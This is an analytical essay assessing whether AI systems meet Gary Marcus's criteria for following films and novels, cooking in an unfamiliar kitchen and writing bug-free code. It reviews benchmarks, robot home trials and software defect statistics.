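It is fair for a model to use the dialogue, because people in a cinema hear it too, but a model that depends on it will miss whatever a film conveys without words. In *CineSubBench*, Nayeem, Chakraborty and Rafiei (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only the subtitles of 1,012 films. The models were better at stating a film's premise than at giving a complete synopsis, which requires the turning points and the ending. Zaranis and colleagues found that pictures were particularly useful for questions about emotions, while subtitles helped most with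 questions about why things happened.

None of these groups reported separate results for scenes without dialogue, which would be the most direct check. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) comes fairly close because its tasks depend on visual information. People scored 80% on two of these tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6% on one and 58% on the other, where guessing gives 50%.

Following a plot also takes more than answering separate questions correctly. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) asks linked questions in groups of four. If a character fakes his own death, for example, the AI has to spot the signs that he has died, notice what doesn't fit, work out why he staged it and draw the right conclusion. In groups like this, it gets no credit for any answer after its first mistake. Human experts scored 90.7 out of 100, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4. The videos averaged only ten minutes, and most dated from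 2025 or later. Letting models reason at length before answering helped when they had subtitles but sometimes lowered their scores when they had only the pictures.

### The newest models

None of the whole-film tests that compared AI with people included the strongest models of late 2026. The best evidence about these models comes from *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which examined 115 video benchmarks for shortcuts. On 35 of them, a model could get close to its usual score without seeing any frames. The researchers also shuffled the frames in 51 of the benchmarks, and models typically kept 96% of their accuracy, which should not happen if the questions depend on the order of events.

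Song and colleagues picked out 840 of the hardest questions that resisted such tricks. With tools for searching and enlarging frames, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered 71.5%. Human volunteers scored 55.0%. The best downloadable video model scored 19.0%, so the low scores that Shaar and colleagues reported for downloadable models are a poor guide to how well the leading models could follow a film.

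Beating people on these questions doesn't show that an AI can follow a film. The questions are multiple-choice and don't require sound, and most have nothing to do with stories. The leading models also did worse on videos longer than ten minutes, though Astra's accuracy fell least. The researchers had another leading model, Claude Opus 5, check the official answers, which may have removed some questions that people would get right and AI would get wrong.

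Still, the improvement over earlier models is large. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.7% on the same benchmark, about the same as the volunteers, and Astra scored almost 25 points higher. On whole films, people outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash by about 20 points. Gains on one test don't fully carry over to another, but Astra is very likely better at films than a small model like Gemini 3 Flash.

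### Whether AI has met the film criterion

AI has not met this criterion on the strict reading. No system has shown that it can give a faultless account of whatever film a judge chooses, and Benzon's slips suggest that even people who know a film well would fail that test.

On the lenient reading, GPT-6 Astra probably meets the criterion, though nobody has shown it directly. A mainstream film tells much of its story through dialogue, which even older models handle fairly well, and Astra is good at searching the pictures for the rest. Marcus also asked only about characters, conflicts and motivations, which is easier than some of what the benchmarks cover, such as camera positions and how often something happens. But people beat AI in both of the whole-film tests they took, and a judge who insisted on direct evidence could reasonably say AI had not yet passed. A test with a few new films,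 a few dozen viewers and 20 good questions about each film would probably be enough to find out, and it would not be expensive.

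## Reading a novel and answering questions about it

Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot, characters, conflicts and motivations. A novel should be easier for a language model than a film, because it is already text. In his letter, Marcus added that the "key will be going beyond the literal text". Three days later, Wadhwa and Marcus restated this as a requirement to "show a real understanding of the material". Marcus did not ask AI to write a novel until his later bet with Brundage.

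For an explanation, Marcus referred readers to *Rebooting AI*, the book he and Davis published in 2019. One of its examples comes from *Farmer Boy*, a children's novel by Laura Ingalls Wilder. A boy named Almanzo has found a wallet full of money and thinks it belongs to a Mr. Thompson. When Almanzo asks whether he has lost a pocketbook, Thompson jumps, slaps a hand to his pocket and shouts that he has, with $1,500 in it. Marcus and Davis ask why Thompson slapped his pocket, and whether he already knew that his wallet was missing. Wilder doesn't explain either point, but a child can work out that Thompson was checking for the wallet and so hadn't known it was gone. To do that, the child has to know that people keep wallets in their pockets and can feel whether a pocket is empty.

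Going beyond the literal text therefore means drawing the inferences that an author expects of ordinary readers, which is much less demanding than literary criticism. Models can now do this well when the evidence is close together. *NovelHopQA* (2025) gave seven models only the passages needed to answer questions about novels, and all seven averaged above 90%. Questions are harder to answer when the clues are hundreds of pages apart, and it is also harder for a judge to tell whether the model worked out the answer or remembered it.

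### Why a famous novel is a poor test

Contamination is especially hard to avoid with a famous novel, because so many people have written about it. In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published a conversation with LaMDA, a language model he had come to believe was sentient. When asked about Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, LaMDA replied that it had really enjoyed the book. Its example of injustice was a factory supervisor's mistreatment of Fantine, who has nowhere else to go.

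One reader objected online that this was the plot of the musical. On stage, a male foreman harasses Fantine and dismisses her. In the novel, the supervisor is a respectable elderly woman who hands her fifty francs from the mayor, and Fantine "bowed before the decision". The reader thought Hugo was asking for mercy toward people who suffer justly, while the musical is about people who suffer unjustly. More people have seen the show than read the book, so a model that predicts text might well mix them up.

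The objection is only partly convincing. In Hugo's novel, the supervisor also treats Fantine harshly, and Fantine also has nowhere to go, because she owes money for her rent and furniture. LaMDA's answer was vague enough to fit both versions, so it shows very little about whether LaMDA understood either.

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models can answer questions about a novel without being given the text. The researchers used a language model to write 11,584 questions about 103 novels, then deleted every question that any of four leading models could answer from memory. They also removed questions that had errors or were too obscure, which left only 1,124. Most of the deleted questions were ones a model had answered from memory.

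Benzon, whose protocol for the film test also covers novels, suggested Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights* as a book whose surface events are hard enough to follow. Brontë tells the story out of order through two narrators. Lockwood, who has rented a nearby house, visits Wuthering Heights near the end of the story and meets several people whose relationships he gets wrong. He assumes a young woman is the wife of Heathcliff, the owner, and then that she is the wife of the young man beside her, but she is Heathcliff's widowed daughter-in-law. A housekeeper, Nelly Dean, later tells Lockwood the previous thirty years of the story, and he learns the ending when he returns eight months later.

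A good question would ask why Lockwood made those mistakes. To answer it, an AI has to separate what Lockwood knew at the time from what Nelly told him afterwards. It also has to see that he was making a natural assumption, that men and women of two generations living in one house are a family. Another good question would ask for the events in the order in which they happened. But study guides to *Wuthering Heights* contain timelines and family trees, so a judge would learn more by asking the same kinds of questions about a new novel. (Benzon himself misremembered where Nelly tells her story. He placed it at Wuthering Heights instead of the house that Lockwood had rented.)

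### How a model takes in a whole novel

A novel takes up much less of a model's context window than a film. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) used 67 books averaging 98,500 words, or about 127,000 tokens, and the longest had 336,000 tokens. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) notes that models with a window of a million tokens have existed since early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 has a window ten times as large. The simplest method is therefore to give the model the whole book.

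Models tend to use a long text less well than a short one. Karpinska and colleagues tested this with four collections of short stories, giving each model either the relevant story or the entire collection. Claude 3 Opus scored as much as 44.5 points lower with the collection, while the scores of Google's Gemini models barely dropped. *NovelHopQA* kept only questions that all seven models had answered correctly when given just the relevant passage. Given 96,000 tokens of text, the two best models, OpenAI's o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still got about 10% of the simplest of these questions wrong, so the extra text probably caused the errors.

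A second method is retrieval. A program cuts the book into short pieces, picks out those that most resemble the question, and shows the model only those. This takes little computation and works for books of any length, but it fails if the important passage has few words in common with the question. A search for "Why did Thompson slap his pocket?" would find the slap, but might miss an earlier page where he put his wallet in that pocket. Letting the model search several times helps. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 50.1% of the questions set by Du and colleagues with one search per question, and 60.6% with up to eight. When given the whole novel, it answered 79.6%.

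The third method is to summarize the book in parts and work from the summaries. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) used language models to reduce books of about 90,000 tokens to chapter outlines of about 8,700 tokens and overall summaries of about 600. The outlines were useful for producing practice questions, but people's questions about a novel often concern details that such outlines leave out. Someone summarizing an early chapter of a detective story doesn't yet know that a detail such as muddy boots will matter later.

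### True and false claims about new books

Karpinska and colleagues designed their benchmark, NoCha, to test long-range reading of mostly new novels. They had 23 people write pairs of claims about novels they had read, each pair consisting of a true claim and a false version of it. The 1,001 pairs cover 63 novels published in 2023 or 2024 and four classics. In the subset the researchers checked, judging 48% of the pairs required evidence from across the book.

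One pair is about *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. In the true claim, a specialist named Nusis can't work out what kind of portal a "reagents key" opens, while in the false one she succeeds. According to NoCha's website, the object is actually the cure for a kind of poisoning, not a key. A reader who knows this can see why Nusis fails.

The model receives the entire book and one claim, and has to decide whether the claim is true. As in the film test by Zaranis and colleagues, it gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 1/2 to 1/4. The rule also penalizes a model that favors one answer, since calling every claim true would get half the claims right but none of the pairs.

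This happened to some extent when the researchers gave GPT-4o only five excerpts from each book. It recognized 90.0% of the false claims but only 33.7% of the true ones, probably because it had not seen the evidence for them. It judged about 62% of single claims correctly, which looks well above chance, but it judged both claims correctly in only 28.2% of pairs.

With the whole book, GPT-4o got 55.8% of pairs of claims right, the highest score of the 11 models tested in 2024. People did far better, though the usual comparison exaggerates their lead because it sets their score on single claims against GPT-4o's score on pairs. A second reader checked 152 claims and agreed with the official answer on 148 of them, or 97.4%. If those claims made up 76 pairs, the four disagreements affected between two and four pairs, so people got about 95% to 97% of pairs right. On single claims, GPT-4o was wrong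 about 23% of the time and people 2.6% of the time.

Some of the errors are the kind Marcus had in mind. In Nora Roberts's *Inheritance*, a ghost named Clover cheers up the heroine with music and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a claim that Clover is benevolent, on the ground that Roberts never states it explicitly. Gemini 1.5 Pro made a similar mistake about Kristen Perrin's *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, rejecting a claim that John was the father of Emily's child. Its explanation was that the text left two possibilities open. But much later in the book, John tells that child's daughter that he is her grandfather.

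The more of the book a model needed, the worse it did:

| Evidence needed to judge the pair | Closed models with the whole book | GPT-4o with 50 excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 59.8% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 47.6% | 45.8% |
| The book as a whole | 41.6% | 41.4% |

The first column averages several models, most of them weaker than GPT-4o, so the columns don't compare the methods fairly, but both show the same decline. Models also did worse on fantasy and science fiction (38.8%) than on historical novels (56.4%), perhaps because they could use their knowledge of the real world with the historical ones.

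A correct verdict didn't always mean that the model had understood the novel. Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's explanations for 69 claims it had judged correctly and found errors in 15 of them. In one case, GPT-4o supported its answer with a quotation about a man grabbing a woman by the neck. The quotation isn't in the novel, and the man never grabs her by the neck.

### Newer tests

By February 2025, the best score on NoCha had risen to 67.4%, achieved by OpenAI's o1-preview, according to Pham and colleagues. Six months later, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had largely solved NoCha's public questions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because those questions are about classics, which models know from their training. Karpinska and colleagues kept the questions about new novels private.

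Yu and colleagues tried to make memory of old books less useful by having language models invent short accounts of characters' earlier lives. People who knew the novels well then judged whether each account was consistent with the book. One account has Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, studying an Indian medical text in Goa and becoming an expert on poisons. The annotators judged this inconsistent because Faria shows no such expertise in the novel. In 88% of cases, the evidence came from more than one part of the book.

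Human readers judged 82% of a sample of 100 accounts correctly, and gave sound reasons for the right answer in 79%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 69%, but gave sound reasons in only 43%. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web, had the highest score of any system for sound reasoning, at 51%. People could consult the novel, while the models had to rely on memory, web searches or about 20,000 tokens of excerpts, which may explain part of the gap in reasoning.

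Du and colleagues' questions are a better test of reading, because the models could use the entire novel and could answer very few questions without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6%, but even a perfect reader might score only around 95%, because the researchers checked 100 of the questions and answers by hand and found only 95 fully correct. Several other models did worse as the books got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the longest novels as on the shortest. Nobody measured how well people would do on these questions.

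Gemini 2.5 Pro also led a smaller test that comes close to Marcus's wording. Fiction.liveBench has 36 questions about 30 stories from a website for fiction writers. According to Epoch AI, a model has to follow the order of events, understand what is in the characters' minds and infer what the writers only imply to answer them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Gemini up to 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of an average novel in NoCha, but was less accurate on longer texts.

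The strongest result comes from *Narrative World Model* (July 2026), which describes a memory system for people writing long fiction. Its developers tested the system with 176 questions that each require several steps of inference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 176 correctly when given the chapters containing the evidence, typically about 14,000 tokens of text. When it had to rely on the memory system to find the evidence, it got about 90% right. Its errors came almost entirely from not having the right chapters rather than from misunderstanding them.

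A perfect score on 176 questions implies, with 95% confidence, a true error rate below 1.7% on questions of this kind. That is lower than people's 2.6% error rate on NoCha, although the questions were different. But Opus 4.8 didn't have to find the right chapters, which is a large part of reading a novel.

Summaries are harder in one respect, because a model has to choose what to include as well as get it right. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can spot false statements in summaries of novels, which they would need to do to correct their own summaries. It covers models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were no longer among the strongest when the paper came out in August 2026.

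### How reliable is reliable enough

On the strict reading, AI has not met this criterion, because no model has shown that it can answer every fair question about any novel. People have not shown this either. Careful readers made mistakes on NoCha, and the readers in the test by Yu and colleagues overlooked things because they were tired or had forgotten part of the book.

The lenient reading requires only that an AI do as well as a careful reader. Traders on Manifold are nearly sure that AI will manage this by the end of 2029, but that doesn't settle whether it already has. One argument that it hasn't is that the best published score on NoCha's full set of questions is 67.4%, against about 95% for people, and an AI that misjudges a third of the pairs isn't reliable. But that score is from a 2024 model. Within a year, Gemini 2.5 Pro could use entire novels without losing accuracy on the longest,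 and by mid-2026 Opus 4.8 was making almost no mistakes once it had the right chapters.

Claude Opus 4.8 therefore probably meets the novel criterion on the lenient reading. It can fit an average novel in its context window and, as a person would, reread particular chapters before answering. Marcus's questions about plot and motivation are also easier than many in these benchmarks, which were designed to find things that models get wrong. The main doubt is whether Opus 4.8 can find scattered evidence in a new novel as reliably as it interprets evidence that someone else has found. No published test has compared it with human readers on that task.

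The case that AI meets the novel criterion is somewhat stronger than the case for films, where people beat AI in both of the whole-film tests that people took. GPT-6 Astra, the model that probably meets the film criterion, is newer than Opus 4.8 and very likely reads novels at least as well. If so, a single system already meets two of the five criteria on the lenient reading.

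## Cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen

Cooking is the only one of Marcus's five criteria that requires a body. He based it on Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot enters a house it has never seen, finds the kitchen, works out which tools and ingredients it needs, and makes a cup of coffee. The Queensland Brain Institute calls this a well-known benchmark in robotics. The test is difficult because nobody can program the robot for a particular house. One family might have a pod machine, while the next has a French press and keeps its beans in the freezer.

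Marcus's task is much harder than making coffee, because a competent cook can make many dishes, most of which take more steps, and a mistake with a knife or raw chicken can hurt someone. His version is easier in one respect, because the robot doesn't have to find the kitchen. It also doesn't have to walk or look human, so a pair of arms on a wheeled base would qualify.

Mantic's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's*, a parody of the coffee test on a play-money forecasting site, asks whether a human will pass the test before 2040 and points out that nobody has demonstrated one who can. Traders put the chance at 76%. The joke has a point, since even good cooks open the wrong cupboards in a stranger's kitchen and burn things on an unfamiliar stove, so a fair judge would compare the robot with them.

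### What one plain dinner requires

To make spaghetti with tomato sauce, the robot has to find a large pot, a pan, a knife, a chopping board, a colander and the food, most of it inside closed cupboards or the fridge. It has to hold an onion firmly enough to cut it and a ripe tomato gently enough not to crush it, and both become slippery when wet. Then it has to lift several kilograms of boiling water and pour it out without scalding anyone.

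A robot also has to judge when the food is done. Cooking times in recipes are only a guide, because stoves and pans differ. A person looks at the onions, smells the garlic starting to burn and bites a strand of spaghetti. A robot that can't smell or taste has to rely on color, texture, temperature and time.

The robot also has to cope when things go wrong. It may have to wash an onion that rolled onto the floor, turn down the heat under a pot that is boiling over, or drain pasta with a lid because there is no colander. Throughout, it must keep the knife away from people and the pan's handle out of a child's reach, and it must switch off the stove when it finishes.

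If every grip, cut and pour counts as a step, this dinner easily takes 50 steps. By the compounding formula, a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish without an error only about 60% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time would do so about 95% of the time. The robot can correct some errors, such as dropping a spoon, but it can't take salt out of a sauce, and the garlic keeps cooking while it retries a step.

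### From camera images to movements

Most of the leading robots now run on vision-language-action models. Developers build these by taking a model that has already learned to connect pictures with words and training it further to produce movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes one such model, from the company Physical Intelligence, that can control several kinds of robot arm.

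When someone tells the robot to clean the kitchen, one part of the system picks the next small job, such as opening the fridge door. Another part can generate pictures of what the robot's cameras should see if the job goes well. These show more clearly than words how to grip the handle. The main model receives the instruction, these pictures, the positions of the robot's joints, and views from up to four cameras, including frames from the past few seconds. It then produces the next 50 small movements, which take one second on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new batch based on fresh images.

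A few seconds of images don't show that the pasta went in nine minutes ago, so the component that picks the tasks also receives a list of earlier tasks.

Figure, a Californian humanoid robot company, also divides the work between a slower part and a faster one. In Figure's *Helix*, the slower part interprets the scene and the instruction, and the faster part adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that added cameras in the palms and touch sensors in the fingertips. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that the sensors can detect a force of three grams.

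Robots have less to learn from than language models, because the internet is full of text but holds few records of exactly how people move their hands and how hard they grip. Developers therefore have to collect much of the data themselves, usually by having a person steer the robot through a job many times while a computer records the camera images and movements. Physical Intelligence also trains its model on robots' own attempts, including failures. It labels each attempt with its speed, its quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes, and then asks the trained model for quality 5 and no mistakes. When Ai and colleagues added worse and worse examples of laundry folding to the training data, the model with labels kept improving, while a version without them sometimes got worse.

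Other developers record people instead of robots. Fox reports that more than 90,000 people a week contribute to Index, Figure's collection of recorded human activity, which grows by about 50,000 hours a day. The makers of Memo, a home robot, have people do chores in gloves that record finger positions and, according to TechSpot, grip strength. Ordinary video doesn't capture grip strength, which a cook needs to get right for both the onion and the tomato.

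### Who is steering the robot

In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, typically by watching through its cameras and moving its arms with joysticks or similar controls. This provides training data, and it can also let a person do tasks that the robot's AI can't yet do. The company 1X is taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home that costs $20,000, or $499 a month. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks.

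If the expert steered NEO through making dinner, the result would show that its arms were good enough for cooking, but not whether AI can cook, because the expert would have made all the decisions. Viewers often can't tell from a video alone what is controlling the robot. *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype* (Black, 2026) reports that in staged videos of humanoids dancing or doing backflips, a person is usually operating the robot by remote control, or else the robot is repeating a programmed routine.

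A demonstration is therefore weak evidence about AI unless its makers say who controlled the robot. They should also say whether anyone told it what to do next, how many attempts failed, and whether they sped up the video. Physical Intelligence prints the playback speed on clips of its customers' robots, and other companies could usefully do the same.

### Trials in unfamiliar homes

When Physical Intelligence announced its π0.5 model (2025), it argued that the biggest challenge in robotics is doing even a simple job correctly in a new place, rather than agility. It tested the model in three real homes that were not in the training data. *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robots consistently succeeded at putting dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and laundry in a basket. These are among the easier household chores, and three homes is a very small sample. A robot that could cope with only 60%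 of homes would still have a 22% chance of coping with all three.

Its successor π0.7, from April 2026, comes much closer to cooking. It can peel carrots and cucumbers, slice a zucchini, make a peanut butter sandwich and operate an espresso machine, all tasks from its training. It can also do some short tasks for which the company deliberately collected no robot data, such as scooping rice into a rice cooker. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms it had not seen, giving it three to six instructions in a row to tidy things away or wipe up spills. They report success rates often above 90% for familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% for unfamiliar tasks or familiar tasks on an unfamiliar robot.

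Even the unfamiliar tasks may not be entirely new to it, so contamination is a problem for robots too. Ai and colleagues could not be sure what related skills were in the training data because the data are so large and varied.

π0.7 is far from being a cook. According to Ai and colleagues, simply asking the robot to cook a sweet potato "would not work", because the job has several stages and takes up to five minutes. Someone has to talk it through each step, such as picking up the sweet potato or opening the air fryer. With this coaching, π0.7 could load the air fryer and toast a bagel. The researchers then used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that picks the next step, and the robot did about as well without a coach, though by then the task was no longer new to it. Unlike a teleoperated robot, a coached one works out its own movements, but a person still does the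 planning, which is a large part of competent cooking.

Figure has run a much bigger trial. In September 2026 its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its latest model, Helix 2.5. The robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. It had practiced all three chores elsewhere, but never in these homes or with these toys, towels and bedding. It succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to ifanr (2026), a Chinese technology site.

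Tencent Technology reports that, under the rules, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys in a room, got no credit for doing part of a job, and failed if a person had to step in for safety. Zhidx (2026), another Chinese site, described a video in which the robot took about a minute and a half to tidy a room, with a person handing it the basket, and more than five minutes to fold four towels, which most people could do in under a minute.

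GeekPark (2026) reported that others in the industry thought Figure's model didn't generalize at all. That seems too harsh, because the model did cope with new homes and objects, though it wasn't tested on new chores. According to Ifanr, Helix 2.5 did about as well in the 30 unfamiliar homes as the previous model had done in a single place where it had trained. Figure's robots also failed often in that familiar place, so unfamiliar surroundings are only part of the problem.

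None of the three chores was cooking, and the robot's 56% success rate on them probably implies a much lower rate for cooking dinner. If the robot did as well at tidying as it did overall, it handled each of about 14 toys correctly roughly 96% of the time. At that rate per step, a 50-step dinner would succeed about one time in eight. The real rate would probably be lower, because food such as a wet onion is harder to handle than a toy.

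Tesla and Google DeepMind have given less reason to think that their robots could cook in a stranger's home. *Fortune* (2025) reported that Tesla says its humanoid, Optimus, already does some tasks in its factories without human control. A factory, however, can be arranged to suit a robot. *MIT Technology Review* judged that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics can perform complex tasks it has seen before but is highly likely to fail at others, according to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

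### Robots in commercial kitchens

Robots already handle food commercially. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) lists CloudChef and Chef Robotics among the companies using its models. Robot.com sells a wheeled robot that packs orders in kitchens and warehouses, according to Popa's *Delivery robot startup Robot.com bets its next act on wheeled humanoids* (2026).

Such robots could become excellent at their jobs without coming close to meeting Marcus's criterion. The owner of a commercial kitchen can keep every ingredient in the same place, buy onions already chopped and limit the menu to what the machine does well. Physical Intelligence's customers also adapt the model to their own task. They collect demonstrations, train the model, watch where it fails, and collect more demonstrations to correct those failures, such as ingredients falling out of the scoop. A new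 human cook also needs to be shown around the kitchen, but already knows how to use basic utensils.

The same objection applies to coffee-making robots. A University of Edinburgh robot can make coffee in a busy kitchen, and π0.7 can use an espresso machine well. But neither had to enter a stranger's house and look for the beans, so neither has passed Wozniak's test.

### The developers' forecasts and Brooks's doubts

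People who build robots have long expected useful ones to arrive soon. In *Stanford robot learns to grasp everyday chores* (2006), the computer scientist Andrew Ng hoped that within a decade his team would develop technology that made it useful to put a robot in every home and office. In January 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, claimed that humanoid robots would match human ability that year, and less than four weeks of the year remain. Musk said in 2025 that Tesla would start selling Optimus in 2026, but by October 2026 he was talking about possible sales to the public by the end of 2027.

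Rodney Brooks, a former head of MIT's AI laboratory who helped create the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, expects most of this investment to be wasted. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argued that human hands depend on a rich sense of touch, and that developers are trying to teach dexterity mainly with video, which contains no touch information. The New York Times quoted his prediction that over the next 15 years "a lot of money will have disappeared". He also thinks humanoids are not yet safe enough to be around people, and has called Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*).

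Brooks founded a robotics company with Marcus and others, so he is not a neutral witness. But his point about touch is good, and developers seem to be acting on it. Figure has put sensors in its robots' fingertips, and Memo's makers record how hard people grip. It is too early to say whether that will be enough.

Even if Brooks is right, Marcus could still be wrong about cooking, because Brooks mainly criticizes humanoid robots and Marcus's criterion allows a robot of any shape. Brooks expects the successful robots of 15 years from now to have wheels and look nothing like people. Physical Intelligence's robots are already mostly arms with simple grippers, some on mobile bases.

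### Whether the body or the AI is the obstacle

One reader of Marcus's letter objected that Marcus could win on this criterion even if AGI existed, because AGI might arrive before anyone had built a dexterous enough body for it. Marcus and Brundage later left physical tasks out of their bet, partly so that unpredictable advances in hardware would not decide the outcome.

The Queensland Brain Institute argues the opposite, that robots such as Boston Dynamics' Atlas are already agile enough for housework but understand the world too poorly to do it. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, likewise said in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids knew how to make them smart enough to be useful. But Atlas is best known for its legs and balance, and a robot that can do a backflip may still lack the hand skills to peel garlic.

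Teleoperation can separate the two explanations. If a skilled person can do a job by steering the robot, its body is good enough, so the AI is the problem when the robot fails at the same job on its own. Ai and colleagues made this comparison by asking ten of their most experienced operators to fold T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms. Neither the operators nor π0.7 had folded shirts with these arms before. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and π0.7 80%. Because the results were so close, the arms and controls may be as much of a problem as the model for this job, though the operators would probably have improved with practice.

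Figure's results suggest that the AI matters more. The company compared two versions of its model on the same chores, changing only the training on Index. Salvador reports that this training raised the success rate from 9% to 56%, so the robot's body was evidently capable of far more than the weaker model achieved with it.

For plain cooking, the AI is probably a bigger obstacle than the hardware at present. π0.7 can peel vegetables and make a sandwich with two-fingered grippers, but it can't plan the steps for cooking a sweet potato if nobody has taught it how. A good test would be to have an experienced cook control one of these robots to make dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. If the cook couldn't do it either, better AI alone would not be enough.

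### Whether AI has met the kitchen criterion

AI has not met this criterion on either reading. No robot is close to coping with every kitchen, and none can yet match a capable home cook in ordinary ones. The closest system is π0.7, which has useful kitchen skills but needs a person to talk it through an unfamiliar dish. Helix 2.5 has been tested in more homes, but only on other chores, and it failed at 44% of those.

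Robots could still meet this criterion by the end of 2029. Trials in unfamiliar homes grew from three homes to 30 in about a year and a half, and better training alone raised Figure's success rate sixfold. But to satisfy Metaculus's rules, a robot would have to cut its failure rate from 44% to 1% while doing harder work at close to a professional cook's speed. The forecasting sites' odds of about one in four seem reasonable.

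## Writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs

Length is the easiest part of Marcus's code criterion, even though 10,000 lines would fill about 175 printed pages. In May 2026 Anthropic's Claude translated a large program called Bun into another programming language. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute at its fastest. At that speed 10,000 lines would take under eight minutes, although none of the code Claude wrote worked at first.

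The other conditions are harder to meet. The AI has to reliably produce bug-free code from a plain-language description or from conversations with a non-expert user. Marcus also ruled out "gluing together code from existing libraries", which are collections of code that programmers reuse.

A judge would have to see an AI write 29 bug-free programs in a row to be 95% confident that it succeeds at least nine times in ten.

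What counts as a bug depends on what the program is supposed to do, and a plain-language request leaves much of that open. Suppose a hotel owner asks for a booking system and doesn't mention what should happen when two guests try to book the last room at the same moment. If the program accepts both, most people would call that a bug, though it breaks no rule the owner gave. A good programmer would have asked the owner how to handle this case. One Astral Codex Ten reader thought that this kind of communication, rather than writing the code, is often the hard part of software development.

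Manifold's "reasonably" bug-free version, which allows as many bugs as a human's program would have, is a better standard than the charitable reading of "bug-free" that another reader suggested. That reading rules out only catastrophic bugs that leave the program essentially useless. It is too lenient because it would allow a payroll program that underpays one employee in 500, which no company would accept.

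### Why testing cannot prove that a program has no bugs

Programmers look for bugs mainly by running a program on examples and checking the results, but they can't try every case. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need almost 600 years to check them all. A program can therefore pass every test its programmers run and still have bugs in the cases they didn't try.

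Ordinary testing can miss many bugs, as it has in compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a processor. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and reported more than 325 new bugs over three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

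Csmith, which tests compilers with random programs, eventually seemed to run out of bugs to find in GCC and LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Other techniques then found many more. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) explain that a tool like Csmith stops finding bugs because its programs never exercise certain parts of the compiler, which may still be faulty. After decades of testing, new bugs in GCC and LLVM still turn up quickly. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) describes a 72-hour search that led to 122 bug reports, 106 of which developers have confirmed.

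### How few defects a clean program allows

Suppose a programmer's finished code averages *d* defects per 1,000 lines, and defects occur independently. A 10,000-line program then averages 10*d* defects, and the chance that it has none is *e*^(−10*d*).

| Defects per 1,000 lines | Average number in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

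For a 10,000-line program to have a 90% chance of containing no bugs, its code must average no more than about one bug per 100,000 lines. A programmer who makes one mistake per 1,000 lines would have to find and fix 99% of them before handing over the program.

In practice, defects are more common in some programs than in others, which makes a bug-free program a little more likely. If half of all 10,000-line programs had no defects and the other half averaged 0.2 per 1,000 lines, the overall average would still be 0.1, but 57% of the programs would be free of defects instead of 37%.

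### What a proof adds

In formal verification, programmers write an exact specification of what the program should do and prove mathematically that the code meets it for every possible input, rather than testing the code on examples. A proof assistant checks each step of the proof.

The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, the core part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs from interfering with one another. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 for each verified line, and the whole project took about 25 person-years.

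Writing the code was a tiny part of that work. According to slides from NICTA (2009), the Australian research organization where the group worked, the first version in C took two weeks, and testing and debugging took two months. Verifying the kernel took 12 person-years, and developing the general methods and tools took another 10. The group thought it could repeat such a verification in about six person-years, compared with four to six for building a similar kernel in the traditional way, without a proof.

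The slides also show that testing had found only 16 bugs, and that verification then found another 160 in the C code, or about 21 per 1,000 verified lines. The program was small, and the specialists who wrote it cared a great deal about correctness, but at that rate 10,000 lines would still contain about 210 bugs.

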